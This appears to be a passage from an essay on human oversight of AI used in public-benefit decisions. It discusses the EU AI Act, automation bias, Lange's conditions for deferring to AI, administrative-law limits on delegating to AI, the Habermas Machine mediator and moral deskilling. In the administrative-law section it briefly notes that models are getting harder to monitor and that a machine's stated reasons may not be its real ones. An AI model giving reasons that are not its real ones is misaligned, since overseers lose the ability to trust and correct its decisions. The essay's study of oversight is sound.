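### What European law asks of the human

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Such a system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The authority using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

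These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Until then, European claimants must rely mainly on older protections, such as the data-protection rules on fully automated decisions.

Australia's system, which nobody on the spot could override, would seem to fail the Act's test. But the Act might not apply to it, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Australia's tool may be that kind of software. An older person who gets too little care is harmed just as much whether the mistake comes from a simple formula or from AI.

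The requirement about automation bias may also achieve less than it seems to. In the experiment with the potted plants, people knew that the chatbot was a poor adviser, said they would be reluctant to follow it, and followed it anyway. Officials who are trained to be wary could do the same. It would be better to test them by adding some wrong recommendations to their ordinary work and counting how many they catch, as long as somebody corrects the ones they miss before a letter goes out.

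### One reason among others

If an official shouldn't always follow the machine, she needs some idea of when not to. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) takes up this question for expert knowledge, such as reading medical scans. Lange starts with the view that a verdict from a more reliable source should replace your own reasons. If the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will usually make the result worse.

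Lange rejects this because even a very reliable system can miss something that the user knows, and its good record makes people assume it hasn't. He would have users treat the output as a weighty reason to combine with their own. They should defer by default, but hold back in any of four situations:

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
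- an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a relevant reason that the system probably didn't consider.

A made-up example shows why the grounds for an override matter. Suppose a system gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong. One official overrides it only when she knows a fact that wasn't in the file. She does this 60 times, correcting 45 errors and adding 15, so the total falls from 100 to 70. Her colleague overrides it whenever a result feels wrong. He does this 300 times and corrects 60 errors, more than she does, but he adds 240, so the total rises to 280.

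A councillor who followed Lange's rule would defer to a system on how many households will lose their homes, if the system had a good record of predicting this. Lange's first condition would prevent the councillor from ever deferring on whose loss matters more, because a system can't build up a record on that question.

The weak part of the proposal is that officials defer by default. An official who looks for a warning sign, finds none and defers does much the same as the people who read about the laptop. Lange accepts that his standard is demanding and says few current systems would qualify for this kind of deference.

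### Limits borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures have long given power to bodies that know more than they do. The United States Congress can't work out safe levels for every chemical, so it delegates the job to an agency, which may then pursue aims of its own. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks at how American law handles this and draws lessons for delegating to AI. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but most of its lessons also apply to a benefits office.

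Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must say so very clearly if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. Some questions may be unsuitable for delegation at all. A city council that told a machine to "use an *ε* of 1.3" would be giving it a clear principle, but "make the cuts fairly" would leave the machine to choose the values. American courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", so a council would need a stricter version of the rule.

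Agencies must also notify the people affected by a new rule and consider their comments. This can make the rule better as well as more legitimate, because those people often know things the agency doesn't. For instance, a tenant might point out that the city's records count a lodger who left last year.

Courts often can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer on a technical matter, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than a justification made up later. Caputo suggests that this check might work even better with AI, since researchers can inspect a model in ways they can't inspect an official. That hope looks weaker now that models are getting harder to monitor, and a council that requires a machine to give reasons can't yet be sure they are the real ones.

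Until 2024, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice because it decided that agencies had too much freedom to define their own powers. The same worry applies when a council gives an AI ambiguous instructions. If the AI settles the ambiguity in each case and officials accept its reading, the council will have delegated more power than it voted to delegate.

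### Helping people find a compromise

AI can also help people before they decide, without recommending its own answer. DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, acts as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate a vote, then shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system drafts a revision.

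People preferred the machine's statements to human ones 56 per cent of the time, which is a modest margin. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so we can't conclude from this result that the machine would beat a professional. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority as well as the majority, which is encouraging if you worry about how a vote-maximising machine would treat five residents who need expensive care.

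Later projects have used AI with far larger groups. In early 2025, almost 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky took part in an online consultation about its future. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of over 80 per cent of those who voted on them. But residents didn't have to choose between the ideas or say who should pay. They would find it much harder to agree on which two thousand households should lose their rent support.

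The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If a group wrongly believes that a cut will make nobody homeless, its agreed statement may rest on that mistake. Some participants may also accept a fluent statement because nothing in it looks wrong, much as people accepted the advice about the laptop. The written criticisms offer some protection because each person has to find something to say about the draft. When a group still can't agree, councillors learn more from two clear statements of the disagreement than from one vague sentence that everybody can sign.

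### Losing the skill to judge

All these roles need officials who can tell a good argument about fairness from a bad one. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) warn of moral deskilling, in which people who let machines solve moral problems gradually get worse at solving them on their own. They compare it to losing your sense of direction by always relying on satellite navigation. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has measured whether years of AI advice make officials worse at moral judgment.

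Their remedy depends on how the machine is designed. If you tell a friend that it's raining, her belief depends on your reliability, but if you point at the window, she sees for herself. They want moral advisers that point, mainly by asking users questions and drawing their attention to things they have overlooked. Such a machine might improve people's judgment. Professional Go players got better after studying how AI programs play, and a housing officer might likewise learn to notice a kind of hardship she used to miss.

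The laptop experiments suggest that printing reasons under each recommendation won't be enough, since people given reasons weren't clearly more persuaded than people given none. Asking officials to write down their own view first may not be enough either, because participants in the second and third experiments did that and still moved towards the machine's answer. A written first view would at least let a manager see how often each official changes her mind, and in which direction.

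Staff probably need to practice on real cases to keep their skill. An office could have them decide one file in twenty without the machine, which would also let it regularly compare their decisions with the machine's. If the machine is better, some claimants in that group will get worse decisions so that staff can still catch its errors in everyone else's cases. This harm will grow as the machine improves.
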